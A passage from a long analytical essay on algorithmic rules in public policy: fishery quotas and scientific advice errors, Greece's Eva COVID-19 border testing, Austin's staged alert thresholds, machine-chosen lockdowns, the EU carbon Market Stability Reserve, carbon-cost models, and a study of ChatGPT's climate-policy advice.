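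The EU had criticised the deal. French fishing representatives complained that it let the four nations overfish a fragile stock and still sell their catch in the EU. In March 2026, Black Belt News Network reported, the EU raised its own mackerel quotas to match. The EU faced the same trap as the hundred drivers. If the EU alone had kept to the scientists' figure, only its fleets would have given up catch, and other fleets could have caught much of what they left.

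Governments eventually took some steps to enforce the limit, at least against Russia, without involving an algorithm. In June 2026 the other members of the North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC) voted to restrict Russia's mackerel catch in international waters to 1,495 tonnes. They barred their own vessels from refuelling Russian boats that exceeded it or taking fish from them at sea. The EU, the United Kingdom and Iceland also closed their ports to Russian vessels carrying more than the limit. Fishnews reports that the commission gave Russia 1,765 tonnes for 2027, with sanctions for exceeding it, and that Russia voted against this.

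All six coastal parties agreed in October 2026 to a total quota for 2027 that matched the advice, but again put off deciding how to share it, according to Fishnews' *По атлантической скумбрии назначили общую квоту*. They may yet adopt a rule for setting the total. When the four states made their deal in December 2025, they asked ICES to test a sloping harvest formula with limits on how much the catch could change each year. They also asked it to simulate catches that were always 10%, 20% or 30% above the advice, a sensible request given their record of exceeding it. With Greenland, they later asked ICES to test rules for rebuilding the stock that would allow some fishing even while it was below safe limits, according to ICES's *Technical service regarding the impacts of different rebuilding Harvest Control Rules*.

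### When the scientists were wrong

Comparing catches with the advice makes sense only if the advice was right, and for mackerel it has been badly wrong at least once. In May 2019, ICES more than doubled its advice for that year, to 770,358 tonnes, after a review concluded that it had underestimated the stock (Kyst og Fjord, *Havfiskerne er godt tilfreds med revidert makrallråd*). Norwegian fishers said they had been sure all along that the method was wrong.

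The EU, Norway and the Faroe Islands had set a limit of about 654,000 tonnes for 2019, which was far above the original advice but below the revised advice. The actual catch, 838,441 tonnes, was 9% above the revised figure and more than double the original one. Someone judging the ministers in April would therefore have reached a very different verdict from someone judging them in June. The largest overshoot in recent years, 86% in 2018, may look worse than it was for the same reason.

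The 2019 error was not the only one. ICES acknowledged in *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1–8 and 14, and in Division 9.a* (2024) that successive assessments had revised estimates of the 2010s stock upwards. Another review in 2025 raised the estimates again, mainly because scientists changed their assumption about how many mackerel die of natural causes.

That assumption matters because nobody can count a generation of fish when it is young. Suppose surveys find 100 old fish from one generation. If half the generation has died since it was young, there were once 200 fish. If 60% has died, there were 250. Assuming a higher death rate therefore raises the estimate of the past stock, even though the survey count is the same.

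Although the review raised the estimate of the stock, it also raised the lower limit, which scientists calculate from the same history, and mackerel still fell below it. Two Norwegian scientists, Espen Johnsen and Are Salthaug, told FiskerForum that the new model showed far fewer young fish had joined the stock in the past ten years than in the five before. They considered this the main reason for the stock's decline from 2013 to 2022. Fleets had also caught more than ICES recommended. If Johnsen and Salthaug are right, keeping to the recommended catches would have slowed the decline but not prevented it.

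Scottish fishers rejected the 2026 advice. Richard Williamson, who chairs a fishermen's association, said that the stock was smaller than ten years earlier but in better shape than two years earlier. In The Shetland Times' *Mackerel fishermen slam catch advice* (2025), Simon Collins of the Shetland Fishermen's Association accused ICES of "fag-packet choices", meaning rough sums done on the back of a cigarette packet. Both men represent people who would lose money if catches were cut. But Williamson pointed out that fishers had also objected when they thought advice was too high, as with North Sea herring in 2024.

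More than 40% of the spawning stock forecast for 2027 was fish aged two and three, and scientists had to guess their numbers from those of past years. ICES's expert group based the guess on the years since 2014. The group that drafts the advice switched to the years since 2017, to reflect the recent shortage of young fish. The Pelagic Advisory Council, which represents the fishing industry and other interested groups, objected in its *PelAC MIRIA Statement 2026* (2026) that the experts should make such choices. ICES's tonnages looked precise, but they depended partly on a judgement that people within ICES disagreed about.

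A year later ICES doubled its advice, to 352,938 tonnes for 2027. The spawning stock was back above the lower limit, according to Local.fo's *Rising catch quotas offer potential boon for Faroese pelagic fleet*, citing another news outlet. New data probably helped. The *IESSNS survey report 2026* (2026), on that summer's trawl survey, found that fish born in 2024 were among the most abundant in the sea. The year before, scientists had to guess the numbers of these and other young fish. The 2026 survey was also more precise than the previous one.

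The advice could have doubled without the number of fish doubling. If a stock above the lower limit goes back to the usual formula, the new advice should be compared with the 299,010 tonnes that this formula gave for 2026, and it is only 18% higher. The rest of the increase would come from dropping the stricter test. ICES's approach has the kind of sudden jump that Butterworth warned against, since switching formulas at the 2025 stock size changed the catch by 71%.

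The recovery is poor evidence that the fishers were right and the model wrong, because the 2025 forecast gave the stock a 43% chance of being above the limit in 2027 even with a catch of 299,010 tonnes. The Marine Stewardship Council's *Makrele, Altanto-Skandischer Hering und Blauer Wittling unter doppeltem Druck* describes the improvement as slight and the stock as still close to a critical limit. The council, which certifies sustainable fisheries, withdrew its label from these because of the overfishing.

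A similar dispute arose over cod on the Faroe Plateau in late 2026. ICES advised a catch of 552 tonnes for 2027, 91% less than its previous advice, while boats were on course to land nearly 11,000 tonnes in 2026. Local.fo's *Extreme cod quota proposal sparks debate over fisheries advice* quotes critics who say that politicians largely ignored some earlier advice of this kind and the cod rebounded within a year or two. The critics suspect that the fish move into deep water where surveys miss them, and point to unusually large pebbles in the stomachs of some cod, which scientists have not investigated.

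The rebounds would be better evidence if the critics had also counted the times when politicians ignored the advice and the fish did not come back, because people tend to remember the warnings that proved false. Still, by ICES's own figures, a drastic cut might make little difference. The cod have a 50% chance of recovering above the limit by 2028 with a catch of 552 tonnes, and a 55% chance with no fishing at all.

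Mistakes like these are a reason to test a rule against many possible errors, as the tuna scientists did, and to let it correct itself as data arrive. They are also a reason not to give machines authority over catches or follow each year's best estimate exactly. If a program had enforced ICES's original figure in 2019, boats would have stayed in port for months because of a faulty method.

### Beyond two stocks

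Tuna and mackerel differ in too many ways for a fair comparison. Blue whiting is a better match for mackerel because largely the same countries fish both, ICES advises on both, and those countries have not agreed on how to divide either catch. The main relevant difference is that blue whiting has an agreed rule for setting the total catch. If such a rule restrained fleets, blue whiting catches should exceed the limit by much less than mackerel catches do.

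| Year | Blue whiting: catch above the rule's limit | Mackerel: catch above the advice |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | 32% |
| 2023 | 27% | 35% |
| 2024 | 17% | 21% |
| 2025 (provisional) | 21% | 31% |

The average excess is 26% for blue whiting and 30% for mackerel, a small difference, though four years of data on two stocks can't establish much. The rule ended the argument over the total but left overfishing almost unchanged. Blue whiting is in far better condition than mackerel, and since the overshoots are so similar, the reason may well be luck in how many young fish joined each stock. Failing to agree on shares doesn't always lead to large overshoots. The same governments have not divided up the region's herring either, and the Marine Stewardship Council says herring catches have recently moved closer to the advice.

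Cefas, the UK government's fisheries science centre, judged that 31 of the country's 79 catch limits for 2026 (39%) were in line with scientific advice. Speare-Cole, in *Conservationists call for end to overfishing as experts issue zero-catch advice*, also reports the official finding that most of the limits the UK negotiated were not in line with the advice. Mackerel is therefore not an isolated case, and governments often depart from scientific advice when they are free to do so.

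The count measures how often ministers followed the advice, and it can't show whether following it helped the fish. Comparing the 31 stocks with the other 48 would be misleading, because ministers can easily follow advice that allows a large catch from a healthy stock. They find it much harder with stocks like Irish Sea cod, for which ICES advised no catch in 2027. The stocks for which ministers followed the advice would therefore look healthier even if following it made no difference.

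Some departures from scientific advice also have a practical reason. Boats off the Faroe Islands often catch cod and haddock together. For 2027, ICES advised cutting the cod catch there by 91% and raising the haddock catch by 22%. A fleet can't easily do both. When advice treats each stock separately, somebody still has to decide how much haddock to give up to protect the cod.

A fair test would compare pairs of stocks in similar condition, one with a binding rule and one without, over decades. It would also need to account for how governments choose where to adopt rules. They tend to adopt them where a few parties already get along and the fish is valuable enough to pay for surveys, tagging and inspections. Those stocks might have recovered without a rule. The tuna case has most of these advantages, so its success is little evidence that a rule would work for a cheap fish caught by twenty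 countries that disagree.

### Trained rules in simulated seas

Researchers can avoid some of these difficulties by simulating the fishery and testing different rules from the same starting point. They have done this to see whether a neural network trained by reinforcement learning can outperform the simple formulas in use.

*Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) tested a neural network on a simulated fishery with three interacting species and compared it with two standard kinds of rule. One kind takes the same share of the fish every year. The other leaves a fixed amount in the sea and takes the surplus, so if the amount is 50,000 tonnes, fleets may catch 20,000 from a stock of 70,000 and nothing from a stock of 45,000. The network outperformed both. It had learned a version of the second rule in which the amount to leave in the sea depended on the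 abundance of the other species. For instance, if a predator was abundant, such a rule could leave more of its prey in the sea.

Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger and colleagues studied walleye in Alberta's lakes. Walleye produce few young in most years and a great many in occasional, unpredictable years. The researchers scored each rule on three objectives. The first was the total catch. The second also counted the catch but gave less credit for each extra fish in a good year, so it favoured steady fishing. The third counted only large fish, for anglers who want a trophy, and the network's 30% gain over the best of the simpler rules was on this objective.

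A formula whose only input is the total weight of the stock gives the same result for a lake with a few big walleye as for one with many small ones, if the total weight is the same. The difference hardly matters for total catch, but it is most of what a manager needs to know for trophy fishing. The network had this information because its inputs included the fish's average weight. In the three-species fishery, the numbers of the other species likewise gave it information that the formula lacked.

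Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra information rather than from the network, and people could use that information without handing the decision to the network. Managers of a trophy lake could change an ordinary formula so that it lowers the permitted catch whenever the average fish is small. They could test the revised formula in the same simulator, see how much of the 30% it recovers, and publish it for anglers to read.

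## What happened in epidemics

The neural networks that beat simple fishing rules did so in simulations, but in the summer of 2020 Greece used a learning program to choose which travellers to test for COVID-19. Austin, Texas, used a simpler tool, a set of thresholds for tightening and relaxing restrictions. Other researchers tried using programs to choose whole packages of restrictions, but tested them mainly in computer simulations.

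### Testing travellers in Greece

When Greece reopened to tourists, it had far fewer tests than visitors. In August and September, about 42,000 households a day filled in an arrival form, and the country tested roughly one arriving household in six. Only about 2 travellers in 1,000 were infected. The government first proposed testing at random, but from 6 August to 1 November it used a reinforcement learning system called Eva to choose whom to test. Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues describe the system in *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*.

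Eva sorted travellers into types, starting with their country of origin. Once a week, it checked whether people from any region were testing positive notably more often than people from their country as a whole, and if so made that region a separate type. Age and sex never improved the predictions, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household.

The program then estimated the infection rate of each type from the latest two weeks of results. For rare types, the raw rate was nearly useless. Suppose Eva tests 50 people from a small country and one is infected. The raw rate is 2%, ten times the usual rate, but it depends on a single person. Eva therefore blended each type's results with the average for countries under the same travel rules:

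estimated rate = (*a* + number infected) ÷ (*a* + *b* + number tested)

Here *a* and *b* work like the positive and negative results of earlier, imaginary tests. If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 449.1, the average is 0.2%, and the small country's estimate is 1.9 ÷ 500, or 0.38%. If 100 people out of 5,000 had tested positive, the raw rate would also be 2%, but the estimate would be 1.85%, because the real results would far outnumber the imaginary ones.

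Eva gave each type a risk score that rose with both its estimated infection rate and the uncertainty of that estimate. A type with an estimate of 0.3% from 40 tests could outrank one with 0.4% from 5,000, since its true rate might be much higher. Testing only the types with the highest estimates would have found many infections at first, but within days Eva would have had no recent results for the other types and could have missed an outbreak among them.

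Eva had to assign thousands of tests each morning, but results took up to two days. Without new results, the same type would have kept the top score all day. After assigning each test, Eva therefore reduced its uncertainty about that type as if an average result had already come back. This lowered the type's score, so other types were tested too. The designers also adjusted the system so that every type with enough arrivals received at least 500 tests a fortnight.

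Officials set the number of tests available at each of the 40 entry points, and Eva alone decided how to use them. In the peak season, Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have. The ratio fell to 1.36 in October, when fewer people arrived. Greece could then test a larger share of them, so it mattered less whom Eva chose.

Bastani and colleagues also compared Eva with testing based on published cases, deaths or share of positive tests in travellers' home countries. Eva found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many infected travellers as these methods in the peak season, but only 1.09 to 1.14 times as many in October. Models using only the published figures were little better than guessing at identifying which countries' travellers were high-risk. Given one high-risk and one low-risk country, they ranked the two correctly 50% to 52% of the time. However, the researchers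 used Eva's own estimates to decide which countries counted as high-risk.

No Greek airport tested at random alongside Eva for comparison, so the designers used the results of Eva's tests to estimate what random testing would have found. If Eva tested one in five travellers of some type and found 3 infections, about 15 travellers of that type were probably infected, and randomly testing one in ten would have caught one or two. This is a standard method, but the people who built and ran the system did the calculation. Their figures count infected travellers and don't show how many infections Eva prevented in Greece. Rayo, Faulkner and colleagues (2023), in *Using Bandit Algorithms to Maximize SARS-CoV-2 Case-Finding*, later studied whether related methods could help find cases.

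### When to tighten restrictions in Austin

Austin introduced its five-stage guidelines on 13 May 2020. The main indicator was the seven-day average of daily COVID-19 hospital admissions. *Design of COVID-19 staged alert systems to ensure healthcare capacity* (Yang, Sürer and colleagues, 2021) explains that case counts rise and fall with the amount of testing, while deaths come weeks after infection. *Infectious disease surveillance needs for the United States* (2023) points out that the city could use admissions only because local authorities had required hospitals to report them daily since April.

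To find the best thresholds, the designers simulated 300 possible epidemics. Their model had four stages, each of which reduced the spread of the virus by a set amount. A day in the mildest stage added 1 penalty point, and each stricter stage added ten times as many as the last, up to 1,000 a day in the strictest. The computer searched for the thresholds with the lowest expected penalty that left intensive care with enough beds in at least 95% of the simulations. For the year from October 2020, with 331 beds, these were 10, 20 and 120 admissions a day.

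The designers then tried these thresholds and four other rules on 300 new simulations:

| Rule | Median days in the strictest stage | Chance that intensive care runs out of beds |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised, four stages | 14 | 2.7% |
| Optimised, two stages | 65 | 1.7% |
| Optimised for all hospital beds, not intensive care | 0 | 20% |
| French thresholds, based on intensive care occupancy | 39 | 38% |
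| Harvard thresholds, based on new cases | 42 | 0% |

The French rule started a lockdown only once COVID-19 patients filled 60% of intensive care beds, by which time many more people were infected. It therefore led to a longer lockdown and a greater risk of running out of beds. But the comparison is biased towards the optimised rule, because its designers had fitted it to Austin and to the two outcomes in the table.

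Austin's officials treated the thresholds as a guide. On 30 June 2020, when the average was 55 and rising, the city changed the trigger for Stage 5, the strictest stage, from 70 to a range of 70 to 123 (Pagano, 2020, *City revises Covid-19 guidelines chart*). A week later the average reached 74.8, partly because hospitals had corrected their figures, according to the Austin Monitor (2020). Officials kept the city in Stage 4 and said they would also consider other indicators. The average soon fell. The officials may have been right to change the trigger, since the published analysis later put the best threshold at 120.

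They also departed from the chart by being more cautious. In August they stayed at Stage 4 even though admissions had been in the Stage 3 range for several days, Community Impact (2020) reported.

In October the hospitals cut their estimate of intensive care capacity from 331 beds to 200. The designers recalculated and found that the two strictest stages should start earlier. According to Yang and colleagues, the city delayed announcing this to protect public trust, but still left ample time to prepare people before admissions reached the new triggers. Community Impact's account of Stage 4 doesn't fit this. It reported that the trigger was 40 until the city moved to Stage 4 in November, when average admissions were 32 and the new trigger was 30. Residents watching the chart would have expected to stay in Stage 3.

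The average passed the next threshold, 50, on 21 December, and Austin declared Stage 5 two days later, according to CultureMap Austin's *Austin enters final Stage 5 in risk-based coronavirus guidelines*. But Audacy reported that the move changed no local orders or rules. The Texas attorney general had threatened legal action in the spring, so local officials could only recommend that people avoid gatherings, according to The Austin Chronicle's *Ten Key Moments in Austin's Year With the Coronavirus* (2020).

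On 29 December the mayor and the county's chief executive tried to go further by ordering restaurants to stop indoor dining late at night over the New Year holiday. The governor had barred local officials from imposing stricter rules than his own, and he and the attorney general urged restaurants to stay open. The state's supreme court blocked the orders on 1 January, The Texas Tribune (2021) reported. Three days later the admissions average reached a new high of 76.6.

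Intensive care peaked just below 200 patients on 12 January. Yang and colleagues credit the move to Stage 5 with preventing worse. The move may have helped by alarming people into staying at home, but it didn't test the rule they had simulated, in which the strictest stage meant a stay-at-home order. They also report that Austin's county had 73 COVID-19 deaths per 100,000 people by March 2021, compared with 161 in Texas. Austin may have done better for other reasons, such as its residents' ages or jobs. Yang's co-authors include Austin's mayor and its health authority, who had an interest in the system's success.

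The designers kept revising the system. In *Projections for Austin's COVID-19 Staged Alert System* (November 2021), Arslan, Morton and colleagues added reported cases as a second indicator. The city used the stages until March 2022.

### Packages of restrictions chosen by machine

In Austin, people had already decided what each stage would involve, and the computer chose only the thresholds. In *From Prediction to Prescription*, Miikkulainen, Francon and colleagues (2020) had a program choose the restrictions. They trained a neural network to predict a country's cases from its recent cases and eight kinds of restriction, including school closures and travel bans. A second network then used the last three weeks of cases to propose how strict each restriction should be.

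They developed this second network by trial and error. They started with 250 random versions and used the first network to forecast what would happen over 180 days if 20 countries followed each version's proposals. They scored each version separately on predicted cases and on the total strictness of its restrictions. They kept the best versions, combined them, made small random changes and repeated the process for 110 generations. This produced a range of plans, from strict to lax, for officials to choose from. For Italy in May 2020, one plan in the middle of the range lifted most restrictions but kept schools and workplaces closed.

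The strictness score was a crude stand-in for economic cost. It added up levels from an Oxford University database, in which closing every school counts as 3 and restricting gatherings of ten people or fewer counts as 4. If both prevented the same number of infections, the program would rate closing every school as the better option.

The forecasts could also be badly wrong. For Italy's lockdown in March 2020, the first network predicted considerably fewer cases than occurred. Miikkulainen and colleagues suggest Italians may not yet have been following the rules strictly. They called the system a proof of concept, and no government was using it to make decisions.

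The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge, a $500,000 competition based on this work, began in November 2020 and drew more than 100 teams. According to Cognizant's *The XPRIZE Pandemic Response Challenge*, teams first had to predict cases, then prescribe restrictions that kept cases and costs low. The organisers let the relative cost of each restriction vary. This improved on the fixed score, but someone still had to supply the costs. The organisers judged the plans with a forecasting model because no region could follow several teams' plans at once.

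In *Unlocking the Potential of Global Human Expertise*, Meyerson, Francon and colleagues (2024) later trained neural networks to imitate the 169 programs that teams had submitted, and bred new programs from these imitations. The new programs improved on about three-quarters of the imitations' best trade-offs between cases and strictness. But the same forecasting model both guided the breeding and scored the results. If the model overestimated the effect of closing public transport, for example, programs that closed it would have an unfair advantage in both the breeding and the final scoring.

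Meyerson and colleagues say that some teams were advising local governments on policy during the contest. A commissioner of Valencia's regional presidency coordinated the winning team, and *Open Data Science to Fight COVID-19* (Lozano, Garibo-i-Orts and colleagues, 2022) reports that the team's models were also validated in a real-world setting.

A 2025 review, *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, found no real lockdown or travel restriction that relied solely on reinforcement learning, and singled out Eva as a large-scale deployment. Researchers have continued to study closures. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) uses real intensive care data, and *Learning Pareto-Optimal Pandemic Intervention Policies with MORL* (2025) looks for the best available trade-offs between competing goals. *Empowering Epidemic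 Response*, a review devoted to work on infectious diseases, had appeared by March 2026.

### Quick results and agreed aims

Eva received test results for the travellers it picked within two days. The effects of closing schools take much longer to appear. Miikkulainen and colleagues put the delay between infection and detection at about two weeks, so if cases double every week, 100 a day become 400 before any effect appears in the figures. A program that tightened restrictions whenever cases rose would keep tightening them for two weeks after they were strict enough. A more capable AI might forecast better, but it couldn't shorten the delay.

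Even when figures are available, they are hard to interpret. If cases fall after a city closes its schools, they might have fallen anyway, because people were frightened or because offices closed in the same week. Eva's designers could estimate what other choices would have achieved because Eva made thousands of similar choices a day, whereas a city closes its schools only once or twice.

People also agreed on what Eva was for. With the number of tests fixed, hardly anyone would rather test a healthy traveller than an infected one, except to learn about a type of traveller they knew little about. A wrong choice meant that a healthy person was swabbed and isolated for a day or two, or that one more infected person got through. With closures, people disagree about how to weigh lives against schooling and income.

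Greece treated these two kinds of decision differently within the same system. Eva also identified countries to grey-list, which meant that their travellers would have to show a negative test before they came. Grey-listing reduced non-essential travel from a country by about 39%, a serious loss for an economy that depends on tourists. The designers could have automated the decision with a fixed cut-off, but officials found it hard to say how many tourists they would give up to keep out one infection, and they wanted to consider other factors. Eva therefore only recommended countries, and the government decided. Bastani and colleagues estimate that early grey-listing kept out additional infected travellers, equal to 6.7% of the number caught using Eva.

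Officials had the same daily estimates for both decisions, so agreement on the aim may matter more here than speed. But grey-listing also required a week's notice and affected all of a country's travellers at once, so the comparison doesn't show which difference was the cause.

Local leaders in Austin agreed to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed while imposing strict measures for as few days as possible, and they had daily admissions figures. But the state government opposed closing restaurants and had the power to prevent it. Better thresholds would not have settled that dispute. Making the thresholds binding on the city would not have settled it either, because the city couldn't give an algorithm powers that the city itself lacked.

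Eva's success in Greece is only one case, so it is limited evidence for letting algorithms make similar decisions. No algorithm has run a lockdown, but that doesn't prove one would fail. A government could still let an algorithm run parts of its response without letting it decide on closures. Greek ministries used Eva's estimates to help staff mobile testing units and direct contact tracers. In another epidemic, a program could assign those teams itself each morning, within a budget set by ministers, and within days it would have data on how many infections they had found.

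## What has been tried in climate policy

As of December 2026, no government had let an algorithm set its emissions path. Greece let a program decide which travellers to test, but legislators and ministers still decide how fast a country's emissions must fall. The nearest thing to an exception is a formula in the European Union's carbon market that adjusts how many tonnes companies may emit. Other algorithms have only advised governments, and the few that control a whole climate do so in simulations.

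### A reserve that works by formula

Power stations, factories, airlines and shipping companies in the EU's carbon market need one permit, officially called an allowance, for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Legislators decide how many new permits to issue each year, and companies can save the ones they don't use. By the early 2010s, companies had saved so many that permits were cheap and gave little reason to cut emissions. In response, the EU created the Market Stability Reserve in 2015, which has operated since 2019.

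Once a year, the European Commission calculates how many permits are in circulation, meaning all those issued minus all those used. That number determines what happens at government auctions over the twelve months from September:

| Permits in circulation | Effect on the auctions |
|---|---|
| More than 1,096 million | Governments withhold 24% of the number in circulation |
| 833 million to 1,096 million | Governments withhold the excess over 833 million |
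| 400 million to 833 million | No change |
| Fewer than 400 million | Governments auction an extra 100 million from the reserve |

Withheld permits go into the reserve, and any above 400 million become invalid. The formula can therefore lower the total that companies may ever emit. The EU has cancelled more than 3 billion permits this way since 2023.

The European Commission's *Publication of the total number of allowances in circulation in 2025* (2026) gives the latest calculation. Supply was 20,592,877,431 permits and demand was 19,569,383,229, which left 1,023,494,202 in circulation. The second row of the table applies, so governments will withhold 190,494,202 permits between September 2026 and August 2027, and no minister had to approve this. Those permits are worth about €15 billion at the price of €79.11 that S&P Global reported on 17 July.

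The reserve also avoids the kind of dispute over shares that defeated the blue whiting rule. EU law already fixes each country's share of the permit auctions, the formula's cut comes out of those shares, and a government that dislikes the cut can't issue permits of its own.

The second row of the table works like the sloping line in a harvest control rule. At 1,096 million permits in circulation, withholding 24% and withholding the excess over 833 million both come to about 263 million, so the amount withheld doesn't jump. Under the rules before 2023, a single permit above 833 million would have caused governments to withhold 200 million. A similar jump remains at the lower end, where a fall from 401 million permits in circulation to 399 million triggers the release of 100 million.

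### When the formula steadies prices and when it doesn't

The reserve worked as intended when COVID-19 closed factories and grounded flights. Companies needed fewer permits and saved more of them, so the formula withheld more, which supported the price. Perino, Willner and colleagues write in *The EU ETS Market Stability Reserve* that the reserve handles this kind of shock well because it is unexpected.

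They argue that the reserve does the opposite when companies can see a change coming. Suppose 1,000 million permits would be in circulation this year, so the formula would withhold 167 million. Governments then announce that coal plants will close in 2035. Companies expect permits to be plentiful after that, so the price falls today and they emit 30 million tonnes more. That leaves 970 million permits in circulation, so the formula withholds only 137 million. As a result, 30 million permits that the reserve would otherwise have taken in and eventually cancelled stay in the market. This pushes the price down further, and the plan to close coal plants increases the total amount that companies may emit.

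This mistake happens because the formula's only input is the number of permits in circulation. That number can fall because companies are short of permits, or because they expect permits to be cheap later and see no point in saving them.

Perino and colleagues think the same thing happened in reverse in early 2021. Companies and investors expected the EU to tighten its climate targets, so the price rose. Companies then emitted less and saved more permits, so the formula withheld more, which put further upward pressure on the price. An earlier surge around the 2018 reform, which added the cancellation of permits, is also hard to explain by supply and demand. *Understanding the explosive trend in EU ETS prices* (2019) found that the usual influences on demand had not become more important or surged along with the price. This surge began before the reserve had withheld any permits, so it is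 evidence about how traders react to a coming rule rather than about how the rule works in operation.

Nobody can observe the same market without the reserve, so these explanations rest largely on economic models. *Tail Dependence in EU Carbon Markets* (2026) summarises a 2023 review that credited the reserve with supporting prices during the pandemic but warned that it may amplify price swings after unexpected shocks. Perino and colleagues, however, think the reserve works best after such shocks.

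They propose making the formula respond to the price instead. The EU has chosen to do this in part in its second carbon market, which will cover fuel for buildings and road transport. Under a deal described in The Brussels Times' *EU deal tightens carbon pricing rules to curb volatility in road transport*, 40 million permits can be released when the price exceeds €45 a tonne (in 2020 prices).

### Rewriting the formula in 2026

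In early 2026, the price of EU carbon permits fell by 29% in three months and its volatility reached a two-year high, according to ESMA's *Financial firms keep EU carbon markets moving* (2026). ESMA, which supervises the EU's financial markets, linked this to traders' disagreement about future rules. Energy was expensive, and some politicians wanted to drastically weaken the carbon market or suspend it, according to Energy Connects' *EU Offers Carbon Market Concessions to Tame Energy Prices*.

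On 1 April the Commission proposed a milder change, to stop cancelling permits so that the reserve would have more to release if prices rose. EU governments wanted to suspend cancellation until the end of 2030 and then cancel only above 800 million, according to The Brussels Times' *EU makes critical shift on surplus carbon allowances in landmark deal* (2026). The European Parliament wanted to keep cancelling, but only above 650 million. The two sides settled on 700 million in October. Adnkronos' *Ets, l'Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂* reports that the Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, with 146 abstentions, and that the governments had yet to formally adopt it.

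The new rule's figure of 700 million permits, up from 400 million, may allow up to 300 million tonnes of emissions that the old rule would have prevented. The extra permits would cover three more years of releases at 100 million a year. The new figure came from bargaining, and there was no established way to calculate it. As late as October 2026, *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (2026) described its work as a first attempt to model the best possible reserve directly. Fisheries managers, by contrast, usually test many versions of a harvest rule before they adopt one.

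The EU has nevertheless followed its formula more closely than the governments that set the western bluefin limit followed theirs. While its proposed amendment was pending, the Commission kept applying the existing rule, down to the last permit. Politicians who wanted a different result had to change the law in public and win votes for it.

Governments change this rule too often. Under the 2018 rules, the share they withhold was due to fall from 24% to 12% after 2023, but the next reform kept it at 24% until 2030. In July 2026 the Commission proposed lowering it to 12% from 2028, along with thresholds that shrink by 4% a year from 2029 and a gradual release at the lower end, according to ICAP's *EU Commission publishes EU ETS review proposal* (2026). A Parliament committee was due to vote on this wider reform on 7 December, and ministers hoped to agree their position on the 11th, according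 to Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje*.

A steelmaker choosing a furnace that will last for decades needs to know whether emissions permits will be scarce in the 2040s. If she expects politicians to relent when permits become expensive, she may buy the cheaper, dirtier furnace, just as fishers who doubt a minister's threat buy more boats.

Some revision is sensible, because thresholds chosen for a large market will be too high for a small one. But Mondaq's *Reforming The Market Stability Reserve* (2026) observes that a mechanism designed to remove a surplus now also serves industrial competitiveness, energy security and geopolitical resilience. A formula with one input can't track all of these, so politicians are likely to find new reasons to adjust it.

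### Models that recommend a price

Governments have long used cost-benefit models of the climate and the economy to inform policy. The best known is DICE, which the American economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s. The modeller supplies assumptions about population, economic growth, the cost of cutting emissions, how much a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet, and how much income a given amount of warming destroys. The computer then simulates the future twice, the second time with one extra tonne of emissions. Suppose the extra tonne reduces income over the next few centuries by a total of $80, after the model discounts later losses. A company that can avoid emitting a tonne for $60 should then do so, while one that would spend $100 should not, and a carbon price of $80 would lead both to the right choice. But if many companies cut their emissions, the planet warms less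 and an extra tonne does different damage, so the computer repeats the calculation until the price and the damage match.

Estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide depend heavily on assumptions that a government can choose. Under President Obama, American officials averaged the results of three computer models and put the damage from a tonne emitted in 2020 at about $50. The first Trump administration cut the figure to between $1 and $7, mainly by counting only damage inside the United States and by giving the future less weight. In 2023, under President Biden, the Environmental Protection Agency raised it to $190, using newer models and giving the future more weight.

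A country that counts only domestic damage reasons like one of the hundred drivers, and the models allowed this. Their calculations were correct for the assumptions each administration chose, and the final number looked equally scientific every time. The models could still be useful for advice, because anyone who disliked the figure of $1 to $7 could find the assumption responsible and dispute it. But a government that promised to charge whatever price the model produced would have promised very little unless it had also committed to a fixed set of assumptions.

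### What a chatbot recommends

People can get an opinion on climate policy from a language model without first writing down assumptions. In *Comparing advice on climate policy between academic experts and ChatGPT*, Salekpay, van den Bergh and Savin (2024) gave the chatbot a questionnaire that almost 800 scientists with publications on climate policy had already answered. Respondents had to rate six kinds of policy, including carbon taxes, direct regulation and subsidies.

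Salekpay and colleagues judged most of ChatGPT's answers to be informative and of high quality, and less biased than those of experts from particular disciplines. The experts' average answers differed by discipline, and some experts held opinions that contradicted the evidence. But the researchers suspected that ChatGPT seemed less biased because it gave all the available information equal weight, whether or not it was relevant. That might help an official who wants to know what researchers in general think, but it would not help one who needs to know which researchers are right.

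Some of ChatGPT's ratings are also hard to reconcile. It rated carbon taxes and cap-and-trade, the type of system the EU uses, on effectiveness, efficiency, fairness and political feasibility. Cap-and-trade scored higher on three of these criteria and tied on the fourth. Yet when asked how important each policy should be in a country's policy mix, ChatGPT gave carbon taxes 4 out of 5 and cap-and-trade 3. It gave no policy a 5, but it gave all four criteria the maximum score for importance, which doesn't help ministers decide what to sacrifice.

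The chatbot in this study is several generations old, so its inconsistencies are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. A newer model would probably contradict itself less, but it would still be hard to test as an adviser. ForecastBench compares forecasts with what happened, but there is no equivalent check for whether a carbon tax deserves a rating of 4. The study could therefore compare ChatGPT's opinions only with other opinions.

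### Learning to govern a simulated world

Researchers have also used reinforcement learning to find climate policies, so far only in simulations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in World-Earth System Models to Discover Sustainable Management Strategies* (Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues, 2019) describes a program that managed a very simple simulated planet. One of the paper's models included only the carbon in the atmosphere, the size of the economy and the world's accumulated knowledge of renewable energy. In each simulated year the program could slow economic growth, make renewables more competitive, do both or do nothing. It earned rewards for keeping the carbon below a safe limit and the economy above a minimum.

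From starting conditions like today's, doing nothing led to failure, but the program learned sequences of choices that stayed within both limits until renewable energy took over. This shows that the method can find a narrow path that isn't obvious from the equations. However, the program governed the whole planet alone and nobody could gain by cheating, so it didn't have to solve a collective-action problem.

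In *Crafting Desirable Climate Trajectories with RL Explored Socio-Environmental Simulations*, Rudd-Jones, Thendean and Pérez-Ortiz (2024) ran several programs together on a simulated planet. The programs consistently reached good outcomes when they shared a goal, but rarely did when their goals were opposed. The learning method was much the same in both cases, so the failures came from the conflict between the programs, a problem that governments also face.

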